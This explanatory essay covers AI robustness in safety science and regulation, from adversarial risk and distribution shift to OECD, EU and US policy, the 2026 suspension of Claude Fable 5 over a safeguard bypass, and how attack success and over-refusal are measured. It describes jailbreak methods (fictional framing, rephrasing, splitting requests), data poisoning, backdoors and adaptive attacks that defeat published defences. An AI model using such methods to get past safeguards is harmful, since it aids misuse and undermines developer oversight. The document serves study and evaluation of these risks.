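# Robustness in AI policy: how safety science and regulation shape each other

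## What does robustness mean, and why is it a political matter?

Robustness, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the degree to which a system keeps performing as intended when its inputs, environment or users differ from what its makers planned for. In June 2026 the US company Anthropic took its newly released language model, Claude Fable 5, offline for all customers after the US government learned of a way around the model's safeguards and barred all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaw narrow and said it did not justify a recall. The White House adviser David Sacks, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), found that position inconsistent with Anthropic's identity as a safety company.

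Researchers have used the word "robustness" loosely. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, found no entry for it in the indexes of three influential textbooks on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. They propose that a claim of robustness has four parts: what should stay stable, what changes, the range of those changes, and how much deviation is acceptable. A hospital might say that a program for reading X-rays is robust if its error rate rises by no more than two percentage points across the scanners of five named manufacturers. Nobody could check this claim if it left out the scanners or the two-point limit.

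Robustness is also a matter of degree. Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Robustness* that a change in conditions can make the task itself harder, so that even a theoretically perfect system would do worse. A self-driving car can take longer in heavy snow without having failed, so it is more useful to ask whether it copes better than the alternatives.

### The forms of robustness

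Engineers worried about faults long before AI. Parts break and programmers make mistakes, and when they do, a system should either keep working or stop without doing damage. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Safety and Robustness*, include unanticipated errors and damage among the harsh conditions that a robust system must withstand. A parking assistant whose rear camera ices over is robust in this sense if it detects the dead image and hands control back to the driver instead of steering by the last image it received.

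Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a system and the data it encounters in use. It can cause problems even when nothing has broken. Freiesleben and Grote describe a program that had matched certified ophthalmologists at detecting an eye disease caused by diabetes. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the patients' images because the lighting was poor. They also describe a pneumonia detector that tested well partly because it relied on incidental marks, such as hooks at the edges of the X-rays. A detector like that performs worse at hospitals whose images lack those marks.

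Adversarial robustness is robustness against deliberate attempts to make a system fail. In the best-known example, a small sticker on a stop sign makes an image classifier mistake the sign for a speed limit sign. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) starts from this example. An attacker can also act earlier by tampering with the training data, which researchers call data poisoning. For example, a spammer might use hundreds of fake accounts to mark junk as wanted mail, so that the filter learns to let it through. Some poisoned systems have a backdoor, meaning that they work normally until a particular input triggers the planted failure.

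Language models, which reply to a user's text with text of their own, introduced another form of robustness. Their developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving help the developer wants to withhold. One safeguard is training the model to refuse certain requests. Another is a separate classifier that screens what passes between the user and the model. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to break into a neighbour's wireless network, but explain it in full when the user asks for it as a scene in a crime novel. A jailbreak is universal if it works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

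This last form differs from the others because the system fails only in relation to someone's decision about what it should withhold, and that difference matters for policy. A classifier that misreads a stop sign is wrong by anyone's standard, but a jailbroken chatbot may have answered accurately and well, and satisfied the person who asked. Whether a system behaves "as intended" therefore always raises the question of whose intentions are meant.

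### The worst case, in symbols

Developers ordinarily judge a model by its average error. Let f be the model, x an input, y the correct answer and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The ordinary risk is the loss one should expect on an example drawn at random:

E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, altered this in one place. Before the model receives x, an adversary may add to it any change d from a set D of permitted changes, and chooses whichever does the most damage. The adversarial risk is then

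E[ max over d in D of L(f(x + d), y) ]

The E still averages over examples, but it now uses the worst case for each one. An attack searches for the maximum inside the brackets. To defend against attacks, Mądry and colleagues train the model by looking for the parameters that make this second quantity as small as possible. In their experiments, D contained every alteration that changes no pixel's value by more than a fixed amount, as a rough stand-in for alterations a person would overlook.

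Adversarial risk depends heavily on D. Suppose a model takes one reading between 0 and 100 from each of ten road signs, reports a stop sign whenever the reading exceeds 50, and gets all ten right. One reading is less than 2 points from 50, six are less than 10 points away, and all ten are less than 45 points away. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the model's ordinary risk is 0. The same model has an adversarial risk of 0.1 when an attacker can shift each reading by up to 2 points, 0.6 when the limit is 10 points, and 1 when it is 45. Enlarging D can never lower adversarial risk, since a maximum over a larger set is at least as high. If D permits no change, adversarial risk equals ordinary risk.

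So somebody has to choose D, and that choice is the core of a threat model, which states who might attack and with what access, budget and aim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence. It argues, as a general point about science, that a claim without one is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. If a company says only that its sign reader resists attack, it can dismiss each successful attack as a kind it never had in mind, and a critic can always "defeat" the system by painting over the whole sign.

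An attacker's access matters as much as the size of the change. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) sets out the usual scale, from white-box attackers, who know the model and its defences completely, to "no-box" attackers, who have no knowledge and no direct access. Mądry and colleagues measured how access affects a robustness score. Their network for recognising handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attackers they tried and more than 95% against weaker ones without direct access to it. For small colour photographs the figures were 46% and 64%. These 2017 results on small images are little guide to present systems, but an 18-point gap from a change of attacker alone is a good reason to read any robustness score alongside its test conditions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and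 other machines, warns against comparing attack success rates (the share of attempted attacks that succeed in a given test) across threat models. The success of a planted backdoor and the drop in performance from a misleading patch measure different risks.

D is harder to specify for language models. Hornischer suggests that two prompts might count as relevantly similar if they are synonymous. That works for accidental changes of wording, but a jailbreaker can type anything and has no reason to stay close to an original prompt. If D contains all possible text, failure in the worst case is almost certain, and the formula no longer separates good safeguards from bad ones. *Adversarial Alignment* makes the more general point that attackers without constraints can typically get past any defence, so testing against them is better as a sanity check than as a realistic threat model. It then makes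 sense to measure how much effort an attack takes. Anthropic, for example, aimed to ensure that universal jailbreaks take a great deal of effort to find and that any others are narrow in scope.

Hornischer proves that, under fairly natural assumptions, no useful classifier can have a fixed margin of robustness on every input, so requiring one would not avoid these choices. An image that the model classifies as a 2 can be changed in tiny steps, each producing a realistic image, until it is plainly a 3. If the model's answer must hold for every image within the margin, it must also classify the second image as a 2, then the third, and so on until it classifies the 3 as a 2. By the same reasoning, a model that meets the requirement everywhere gives the same answer to every input. The remedies Hornischer considers are to let the margin vary from input to input or to require robustness only with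 a certain probability. Either way, someone must decide how much failure near the borderline is acceptable.

### Accuracy, cybersecurity, alignment and safety

Accuracy is how often a system is right, and some definitions of robustness don't require it. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) defines robustness as consistency between a model's errors in training and in testing, and accepts that a model that does very badly in both is therefore robust. Freiesleben and Grote instead presuppose that the model works under its training conditions. Their definition is safer for a regulator, because under the first one a firm could comply by selling a uniformly poor product. Robustness and accuracy can also conflict, because some defences against attack may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, though researchers dispute how much.

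Cybersecurity is the protection of a system and its data against intruders. A thief who copies a model's parameters breaches its security without changing its robustness, while the sticker on the stop sign involves no intrusion. The border between security and robustness is unsettled. Jensen and colleagues limit robustness to natural or incidental change and use "security" or "resilience" for deliberate attacks, whereas Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues include adversarial attacks among the conditions that robustness covers. A buyer who sees "robust" on a product sheet would benefit from checking whether it covers deliberate attacks.

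Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the aims its makers intend. A system can be robust but misaligned. For example, the makers of a video service may want satisfied viewers but end up with a program that optimizes for viewing time, and it may do so consistently in every country and despite every attempt to game it. Other systems are aligned but not robust, such as a chatbot that behaves as its developer wishes in ordinary use but misbehaves when a determined user tries to jailbreak it.

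Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and whether a robust system is safe depends largely on which measure of its performance stays stable. Jensen and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that drives the same way whatever the light or road conditions. Its delivery times are robust. Another car slows down when snow hides the road, so its safety record is robust but its delivery times suffer. An engineer could certify either car as robust, but only the second is safe to share an icy street with.

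### How a technical property becomes political

A technical property becomes a political matter when its definition, its required level and the duty to prove it determine who may build, sell or use a system. A research article defines the set D in a line or two, and a reader who thinks it is too small can run another test. When a law or government order depends on the choice of D, a company whose system doesn't meet the requirement loses a market, and its customers lose a product.

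Official texts mostly make the choice in general terms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, says in *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* that AI systems should function appropriately in "conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" and pose no unreasonable risks. This is in effect a threat model without numbers, so someone still has to decide which misuse was foreseeable and which risk is unreasonable. Someone must also interpret the "appropriate level" of robustness that Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires of high-risk systems. Three disputes recur whenever people try to define these terms.

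The first disagreement is over how much robustness is enough. Freiesleben and Grote argue that a program that supports doctors should tolerate far less error than one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Few would object, but the question gets harder when the possible harm is severe, the failure looks small and no one can promise perfection. Anthropic, which had a product at stake, suspects that no developer can currently make a model proof against all jailbreaks, but the government still demanded in June 2026 that it fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*.

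A second dispute is over whose failures count. Both risk formulas are averages, so they can hide high error rates in small groups. If a system errs in 1% of cases for 95% of the population and in 40% of cases for the other 5%, its overall error rate is just under 3%. Whether the system passes depends on whether the rule applies to the average or to the worst-served group. Failures can also build up after testing. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a loan model that treated social groups fairly at first. After some months, privileged applicants had learned to game it, and marginalised groups were paying higher interest rates.

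People also disagree about who may demand proof of robustness and who may supply it. When there is little evidence, whether a system is sold depends on who has the burden of proof. The sale waits if the developer must first show that the system is robust, and goes ahead if an authority must show that it isn't. The developer usually knows the system best but also has the most to lose from a bad result. Outsiders may lack access or have interests of their own. The researchers who found the flaw in Fable 5, for example, worked for Amazon, which Nolan describes as one of Anthropic's top investors.

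Several public bodies now help produce or judge such evidence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests the most capable models for its government and was among those that probed Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

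Standards bodies write the technical documents that turn a general duty into something an engineer can check. ISO and IEC do this internationally, and CEN and CENELEC do it in Europe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar role. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) supplies a common vocabulary for attacks and sorts them by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST describes these guidelines as voluntary.

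## How did robustness become a policy principle?

Researchers made "robust" a prominent term in AI safety agendas in 2015 and 2016, and governments began writing it into official principles in 2019. Officials may not have taken the word from those agendas, since statisticians and control engineers had already used it for decades.

### The research agendas

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter about AI research titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, summarised it as a call to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. *Research Priorities* explained the phrase as meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories included the founders of the AI laboratory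 DeepMind, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and many leading academics in the field.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the paper behind the 2015 open letter on AI, divides robustness research into four areas. Verification means proving that a system meets a formal requirement, and validity means making sure that the requirement is the right one. Security prevents unauthorised people from manipulating the system, and control lets its operators correct it once it is running.

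A proof in this scheme has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, the behaviour satisfies ψ". It can be correct and still be no help, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was a bad requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner asks it to clean up as much dirt as possible. It repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt, which satisfies ψ. Most researchers would now call this a failure of alignment, so in 2015 "robust" covered many problems that now go by a different name.

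*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It lists five research problems, including robustness to distribution shift. Its running example is a cleaning robot. If the robot learned its job on factory floors, it might use chemicals far too harsh for an office, or try to wash somebody's pet with soap.

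Amodei and colleagues worried about systems that perform worse in new conditions, especially when they give no sign of it. Some of them had trained speech recognition programs on clear recordings and found that the programs transcribed noisy ones incorrectly but with high confidence. They therefore wanted systems that often perform well in new conditions and can detect when they are performing badly, so that they can act cautiously or ask a person.

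They also discussed how a developer might predict performance in new conditions. If the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same, the developer can weight each training example by p\*(x)/p0(x), where p0(x) is how common an input x is in the training data and p\*(x) is how common it is in use. For example, suppose a program mishears 2% of clear recordings and 20% of noisy ones. If 90% of the training recordings are clear and 10% are noisy, its overall error rate on them is 3.8%. If half the recordings in use are noisy, each noisy training example gets a weight of 5 and each clear one about 0.56, and the estimated error rate rises to 11%.

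The estimate is useless when the training data contain very few noisy recordings, because a handful of examples then determines the result. It also depends on the assumption that the right answers haven't changed, which nobody can check without labelled answers from the new setting. Amodei and colleagues considered this a particular problem for safety, because a false assumption could lead to failures that no one notices. A hospital that buys a speech program because of the 3.8% figure has the same problem.

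Amodei and colleagues supported work on security, fairness and privacy, but left these subjects out of their paper. They also argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines, which critics had found speculative. This gave ordinary machine learning groups safety problems they could run experiments on. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) continues this line of work by matching specific causes of distribution shift with specific safety problems, so that researchers in each field can adapt the other's methods.

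### European and OECD principles

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body, presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The group wrote that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and that robustness has to take account of a system's social environment as well as its engineering. It also made "technical robustness and safety" one of seven requirements. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on research ethics and data protection, quotes the group's definition, under which systems should "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm". The definition also covers changes in a system's surroundings and people or machines that interact with it as adversaries. It therefore includes both the accidents that Amodei and colleagues had studied and the attacks they had left out.

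The requirement also covered accuracy, reproducible results and a fallback plan. A tax office's chatbot, for example, would have to give the right deadline, give the same answer to the next person who asked, and have a safe way to handle a breakdown, such as passing people to staff. But the guidelines, unlike the later AI Act, were voluntary. The group published its final checklist in July 2020 for developers and users of AI to assess themselves, so a company could do badly on it and still sell its product.

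The OECD's member governments adopted Principle 1.4 on 22 May 2019, about six weeks after the European guidelines appeared, as part of a broader Recommendation on AI. Interoperable Europe's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from it. The OECD explains robustness as "the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks". It adds that existing laws, such as consumer protection laws, already identify which safety risks are unreasonable, and leaves governments to work out how far those laws apply to AI.

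Ministers revised the OECD's robustness principle, Principle 1.4, on 3 May 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, they expanded it to ask for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. They also added a provision on misinformation, under the term "information integrity". *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* notes that traceability and risk management moved from Principle 1.4 to the principle on accountability. The 2019 text's warning about unreasonable safety risks was broadened to cover "safety and/or security risks".

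These edits changed what governments meant by robustness, though the principle kept its name. Traceability means keeping records that let someone find out later why a system did what it did, which helps a person who was wrongly refused a loan. A shutdown mechanism is more useful to whoever operates the system. The OECD kept traceability under another heading, so the loan applicant lost nothing, but robustness now had less to do with explaining harm and more to do with stopping it. Misinformation fits under robustness less well, since a program can produce false news stories reliably under adverse conditions.

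The principles have spread well beyond the OECD's members. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse them, including the European Union. Bodies with no special role in technology also use the term "robustness". The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Ethical principles*, a guide for parliaments that use AI, divides it into resilience to failures and resilience to cyberattacks.

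### The United States before and after January 2025

NIST gave robustness a more limited place in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) borrows an international definition, under which a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST adds that a system should also minimise potential harm to people in unexpected settings. If a delivery robot met a flooded street, it would satisfy the borrowed definition by still delivering its parcels on time, but NIST's addition means it must also avoid the people wading across.

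NIST's framework lists robustness and accuracy under "valid and reliable". It puts misleading inputs and poisoned data under "secure and resilient", though NIST acknowledges that resilience and robustness are related. Fairness has its own heading. NIST warns that addressing these characteristics separately won't make a system trustworthy, and gives a highly secure but unfair system as an example of an undesirable result. It leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment.

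President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), issued on 30 October 2023, used "robust" differently, to describe tests of AI systems. Under its policy section, safe and secure AI requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", and the systems themselves should work as intended and be "resilient against misuse or dangerous modifications". The order defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, such as discriminatory outputs and risks of misuse.

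Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" relied less on trust in developers. A dual-use capability can serve both protective and harmful ends. A large general model met the definition if it could, for example, make it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, even if the developer had added safeguards to block such requests. A model with excellent safeguards therefore fell into the same category as one with none. This rule makes sense if officials expect some users to get past the safeguards, but it gives developers no credit for strengthening them.

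President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, Counsel Stack's annotated copy of the statute. Later that month he signed a replacement (Federal Register, 2025). The new order set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and required officials to find and undo any measures under the old order that hindered it. They also had 180 days to write an action plan. The new order does not contain the word "robust". The NIST framework remained in place because it predated Biden's order and didn't depend on it, although NIST is now revising the framework.

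The British and American governments then dropped "safety" from the names of their testing institutes. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included looking for security weaknesses in American and foreign AI systems, and representing American interests against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome.

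Robustness returned to US policy in the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. One of its headings calls for investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. According to the plan, developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on such models in defence and national security, where lives are at stake. The plan proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, that includes adversarial robustness. It also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, which had defined robustness for American industry.

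### Why the term succeeded

One explanation is that the word sounds neutral. Few people want a fragile system, and a government can endorse robustness without taking sides on race, speech or the distribution of wealth. This fits the events of 2025, when the word survived a change of government in the US and other parts of the same documents did not. But "safety" sounds neutral too, and the American and British governments both removed it from their institutes' names, probably because it had become the label of a particular political programme. Biden's order had "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title and used "robust" mainly to describe tests, so his opponents had little reason to campaign against robustness.

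Another explanation is that engineers know how to work on robustness. Jensen and colleagues argue that it is "often more immediately achievable" than trustworthiness, accountability, fairness or safety, which can be more subjective and demanding, and that it helps to achieve those other goals. Funding was also already available, and they list programmes at DARPA and the National Science Foundation on systems that recognise the limits of their own competence, adapt to new situations and resist deception. An official who put robustness into a plan could therefore point to laboratories that were ready to do the work. Jensen and colleagues have an interest in making this argument, because they are computer scientists and their paper ends with a call for new research programmes.

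The objection to Jensen and colleagues' argument is that how easy a goal is to pursue is a poor guide to its importance. If governments prefer goals that engineers can already pursue, they will spend money on making systems consistent and put off deciding what the systems should do consistently. A program that screens job applicants could turn down qualified older candidates at the same rate in every city and every year, and more research on distribution shift would make this discrimination more consistent. Jensen and colleagues could rightly reply that fairness needs robustness, since fairness is worth little if it disappears when conditions change. But this doesn't show that robustness makes a system fair, or that an agency with a fixed budget should pay for robustness first.

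It is harder to say whether this steering has happened. Britain and the United States shifted their focus away from bias for openly political reasons, and would probably have done so even if fairness had been easy to engineer. Robustness may have been convenient to keep because it is easy to work on, but that doesn't explain why the two countries dropped the other aims.

When Jensen and colleagues call robustness achievable, they mean the kind that helps a car cope with roadworks, and they leave deliberate attacks aside. The action plan also asks for adversarial robustness, which Anthropic's doubts about jailbreak-proof models suggest is much harder to achieve. A government that adopted robustness because it seemed practical could therefore end up demanding the kind that engineers are least able to deliver.

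The remaining explanation is that both companies and governments expect to gain from robustness. Russell and colleagues noted in 2015 that even small improvements in performance could be worth large sums of money, and they cited a warning that society would reject autonomous systems without credible means of making them safe. A company can therefore treat robustness as a way to win customers, while a defence ministry can treat it as protection against sabotage. This explains the breadth of support better than neutrality does, since it gives each side a reason to want robustness rather than just tolerate it. It also suggests that agreement will be weakest when robustness would cost someone money, for instance when a government thinks a product is too easy to misuse but its maker wants to keep selling it.

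### From accidents to adversaries

The change in meaning is clear in a hypothetical case where a language model helps hospital staff decide which patients a doctor should see first. Amodei and colleagues would worry that the model learned from city hospitals and now misjudges farm injuries with complete confidence. The European expert group would share that worry about patients' safety, and would also ask whether the hospital had a fallback plan to protect them.

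Biden's order would also raise the question of whether someone could modify the underlying general model, or get past its safeguards, and use it to make a weapon. The action plan, which considers military uses, would raise the question of whether a hostile state could make it fail. These questions concern danger to the public or the armed forces from someone who wants the system to misbehave. The patient with the farm injury is no safer, and these later questions would not reveal the problem.

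The emphasis changed gradually. Russell and colleagues already had a heading for security in 2015, and thought cyberattacks between states and private actors could plausibly become a source of harm. Biden's order still gave considerable space to discrimination and consumer protection. By 2025, attackers had gone from one item on a list to the main reason for government interest, and several of the items about affected people were gone.

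Not all scientists have adopted this usage. In 2026 the mathematician Desmond Higham introduced a journal issue on AI in safety-critical systems that distinguishes security from robustness. It defines security as withstanding malicious or inadvertent disturbances, and robustness as adapting to natural or unexpected changes in a system's surroundings and training data. An engineer using this definition of robustness and an official thinking of the action plan could agree that a model needs to be more robust and then fund quite different work.

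The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reflects the same division. It discusses unreliable behaviour among the risks from malfunctions, and resistance to jailbreaks under technical safeguards. It finds that jailbreak attacks have become more difficult, but that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

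## How well can robustness be measured?

A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but when a search finds none, a tester with different methods or a larger budget might still find one. Regulators mostly see evidence from failed searches, because developers fix the weaknesses that testers find and then report the attacks that no longer work.

Such evidence can be badly misleading. Researchers who propose a new defence often test it on a fixed set of known attacks and report that almost none succeed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Nasr and colleagues on 12 recent defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Nasr's team designed attacks to counter each defence and got through more than 90% of the time. The original results were accurate for the attacks the designers had tried, but a buyer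 could learn very little from them about how well the defence would hold up against an attacker who had studied it.

### Repeated attempts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, and a low rate sounds reassuring until one remembers that attackers can try again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt on a chatbot succeeds with probability 0.001 and that the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is then

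1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

If a chatbot resists 99.9% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 9.5% in 100 attempts and 63% in 1,000. The developer could truthfully advertise the 99.9% figure, even though someone who spent a weekend attacking the chatbot would probably get through.

By the same formula, a laboratory that makes 1,000 attempts on this chatbot has a 37% chance of seeing them all fail and reporting no weakness. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n failures and no successes, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, a thousand failures rule out rates above about 0.3%, but not the actual rate of 0.1%. The rule applies only to attempts of the kind the laboratory made.

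Real attempts are rarely independent, so a published success rate is hard to extrapolate to more attempts. Gray Swan (2026), which tests AI systems, runs a public tracker that covers prompt injection, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that an AI system reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised the best performer, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, they would succeed about 21% of the time within 150 attacks. But if 2.3% of the test cases were easy to exploit and the rest were impossible, the rate would stay at 2.3% however many attacks they tried. A regulator could distinguish these possibilities by asking for the success rate after 15, 150 and 1,500 attacks. For chemical and biological misuse, persistence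 does seem to help attackers, since iAfrica reports that safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

Attackers can sometimes get a model to comply with a harmful request just by asking. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report by the non-profit FAR.AI, tested four models on 180 undisguised technical requests about weapons and cyberattacks, putting each request to each model ten times. Grok 4.5, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, complied at least once with 15 requests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. Automated judges scored the answers, so the single cases could be scoring errors, but such errors are less likely to explain Grok's 15.

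Developers have some control over how many attempts an attacker gets. If the company with the invented chatbot closed any account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker would have about a 2% chance of success per account and would need to keep opening new ones. Tests that query a model without such limits can make the whole service look weaker than it is. They are still the right tests for a model that people can download, because the developer can't limit attempts on a downloaded copy.

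Ehghaghi and colleagues think evaluators should measure an attacker's effort as well as how often the attacker succeeds. They imagine one model that writes a defamatory article on the first request and another that does so only on the tenth. If the attacker is allowed ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both models. Specialists in conventional computer security would instead consider the "work factor", the computing effort needed to break a system. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to language models by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses.

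In one study, an automated attack succeeded against 99% of requests on a very small model and 97% on a larger model from the same family, so the two looked almost equally vulnerable. But the attack needed about 2.5 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the larger model. The study also compared a model with a version that had received extra safety training. The training cut one attack's success rate from 98% to 75%, but another attack's rate rose from 36% to 67%. A developer could publish either result as a fair summary of the training's effect.

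### The cost of false alarms

A regulator needs to know how many harmless requests a safeguard stops as well as how many harmful ones, because a safeguard that refused every request would stop every attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot receives a million requests and 1,000 of them are harmful. Its developer can choose between two filters.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
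| Share of harmful requests caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Share of harmless requests wrongly blocked | 5% | 10% |
| Harmful requests stopped | 990 | 999 |
| Harmful requests let through | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,950 | 99,900 |

Filter B stops nine more harmful requests than filter A but blocks 49,950 more harmless ones, or 5,550 for each additional harmful request stopped. Harmful requests are so rare that they make up only about 2% of the requests filter A blocks and about 1% of those filter B blocks.

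Whether filter B is worth having depends on what the nine requests were for. Annoying 5,550 users is justified if each request could have helped someone release a nerve agent, but not if the requests were for insulting limericks. In either case, the choice of filter shifts the burden between users, who are inconvenienced by refusals, and possible victims, who could be harmed by whatever gets through and may never have used the product. The developer hears far more often from users than from possible victims.

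The refusals won't affect all users equally either. A filter for dangerous chemistry rarely affects someone planning a holiday, but it may block a toxicologist several times a day. For example, the classifier that Anthropic added before restoring Fable 5 blocked the reported technique in over 99% of tests but also flagged some legitimate coding requests, according to F5's *adversarial tales*.

Testers can measure risk and over-refusal together. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for requests that bear on national security and public safety, pairs each of its more than 1,000 adversarial prompts with a harmless counterpart. It reports a risk score and an over-refusal score side by side for every model. But it still ranks the models by risk, so a developer who wants to rank higher has a reason to accept more refusals. A regulator that fined developers for exceeding a limit on risk alone would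 create the same incentive.

### What mathematics can guarantee

For some systems, researchers can prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the system's answer, rather than trying attacks and counting failures. The proof covers all such attacks, including those nobody has thought of yet. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave a rigorous mathematical basis in 2019.

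The method puts a vote on top of an ordinary classifier. A computer makes many copies of the input image, adds different random noise to each copy, and asks the classifier what each one shows. The answer with the most votes becomes the system's answer. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, which measures its typical size, and let p be the winning answer's share of the vote, where p is above one half. Then no change to the original image smaller than

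R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can make a different answer win. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. It gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64.

The guarantee works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. An attacker can do the most damage by moving the cloud straight towards the region where the classifier gives another answer. If the original answer has 90% of the vote, even this attack must move the cloud at least 1.28 standard deviations (0.64 here) to reduce that share to 50%. For any smaller move, the original answer keeps its majority.

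R is a distance, calculated by squaring the change to each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could change one pixel by 0.64 or 10,000 pixels by 0.0064 each. A sticker that turns a few hundred pixels from black to white far exceeds this limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

More noise increases s, but it also makes the images harder to read, which lowers p. With s = 0.5, a p of 0.99 would give a radius of about 1.16, and a p of 0.5 would give no guarantee. In practice, the computer can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. The guarantee also applies whether the system's answer is right or wrong. If a smoothed classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, it is guaranteed to keep making that mistake when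 the image changes slightly.

Guarantees of this kind suit a camera or a sensor, where the regulator can say how much electrical noise or tampering to expect. They don't work as well for written requests, because the size of a change in wording is a poor guide to the change in meaning. "Which of these mushrooms are edible?" and "Which of these mushrooms are inedible?" differ by two letters but need opposite answers. The same dangerous request can also take many forms that share almost no words. A proof could cover every version of a prompt with up to five changed words, but an attacker could then change six or switch languages. Nobody has the mathematical definition of "the same harmful help" that would be needed to certify that a model refuses every request for it.

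### Does robustness reduce accuracy?

Image classifiers trained to resist attack are often less accurate on ordinary images. In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras, Mądry and colleagues argued that this loss can be unavoidable. They described a simple task with one reliable clue and many weak ones. The reliable clue is right, say, 95% of the time, and an attacker can't disguise it. Each weak clue is barely better than a guess. Together the weak clues are right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them all with small changes.

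A model that uses only the reliable clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. Using the weak clues raises accuracy in ordinary use but makes it collapse under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for any model in this task, accuracy under attack falls towards zero as ordinary accuracy approaches 100%.

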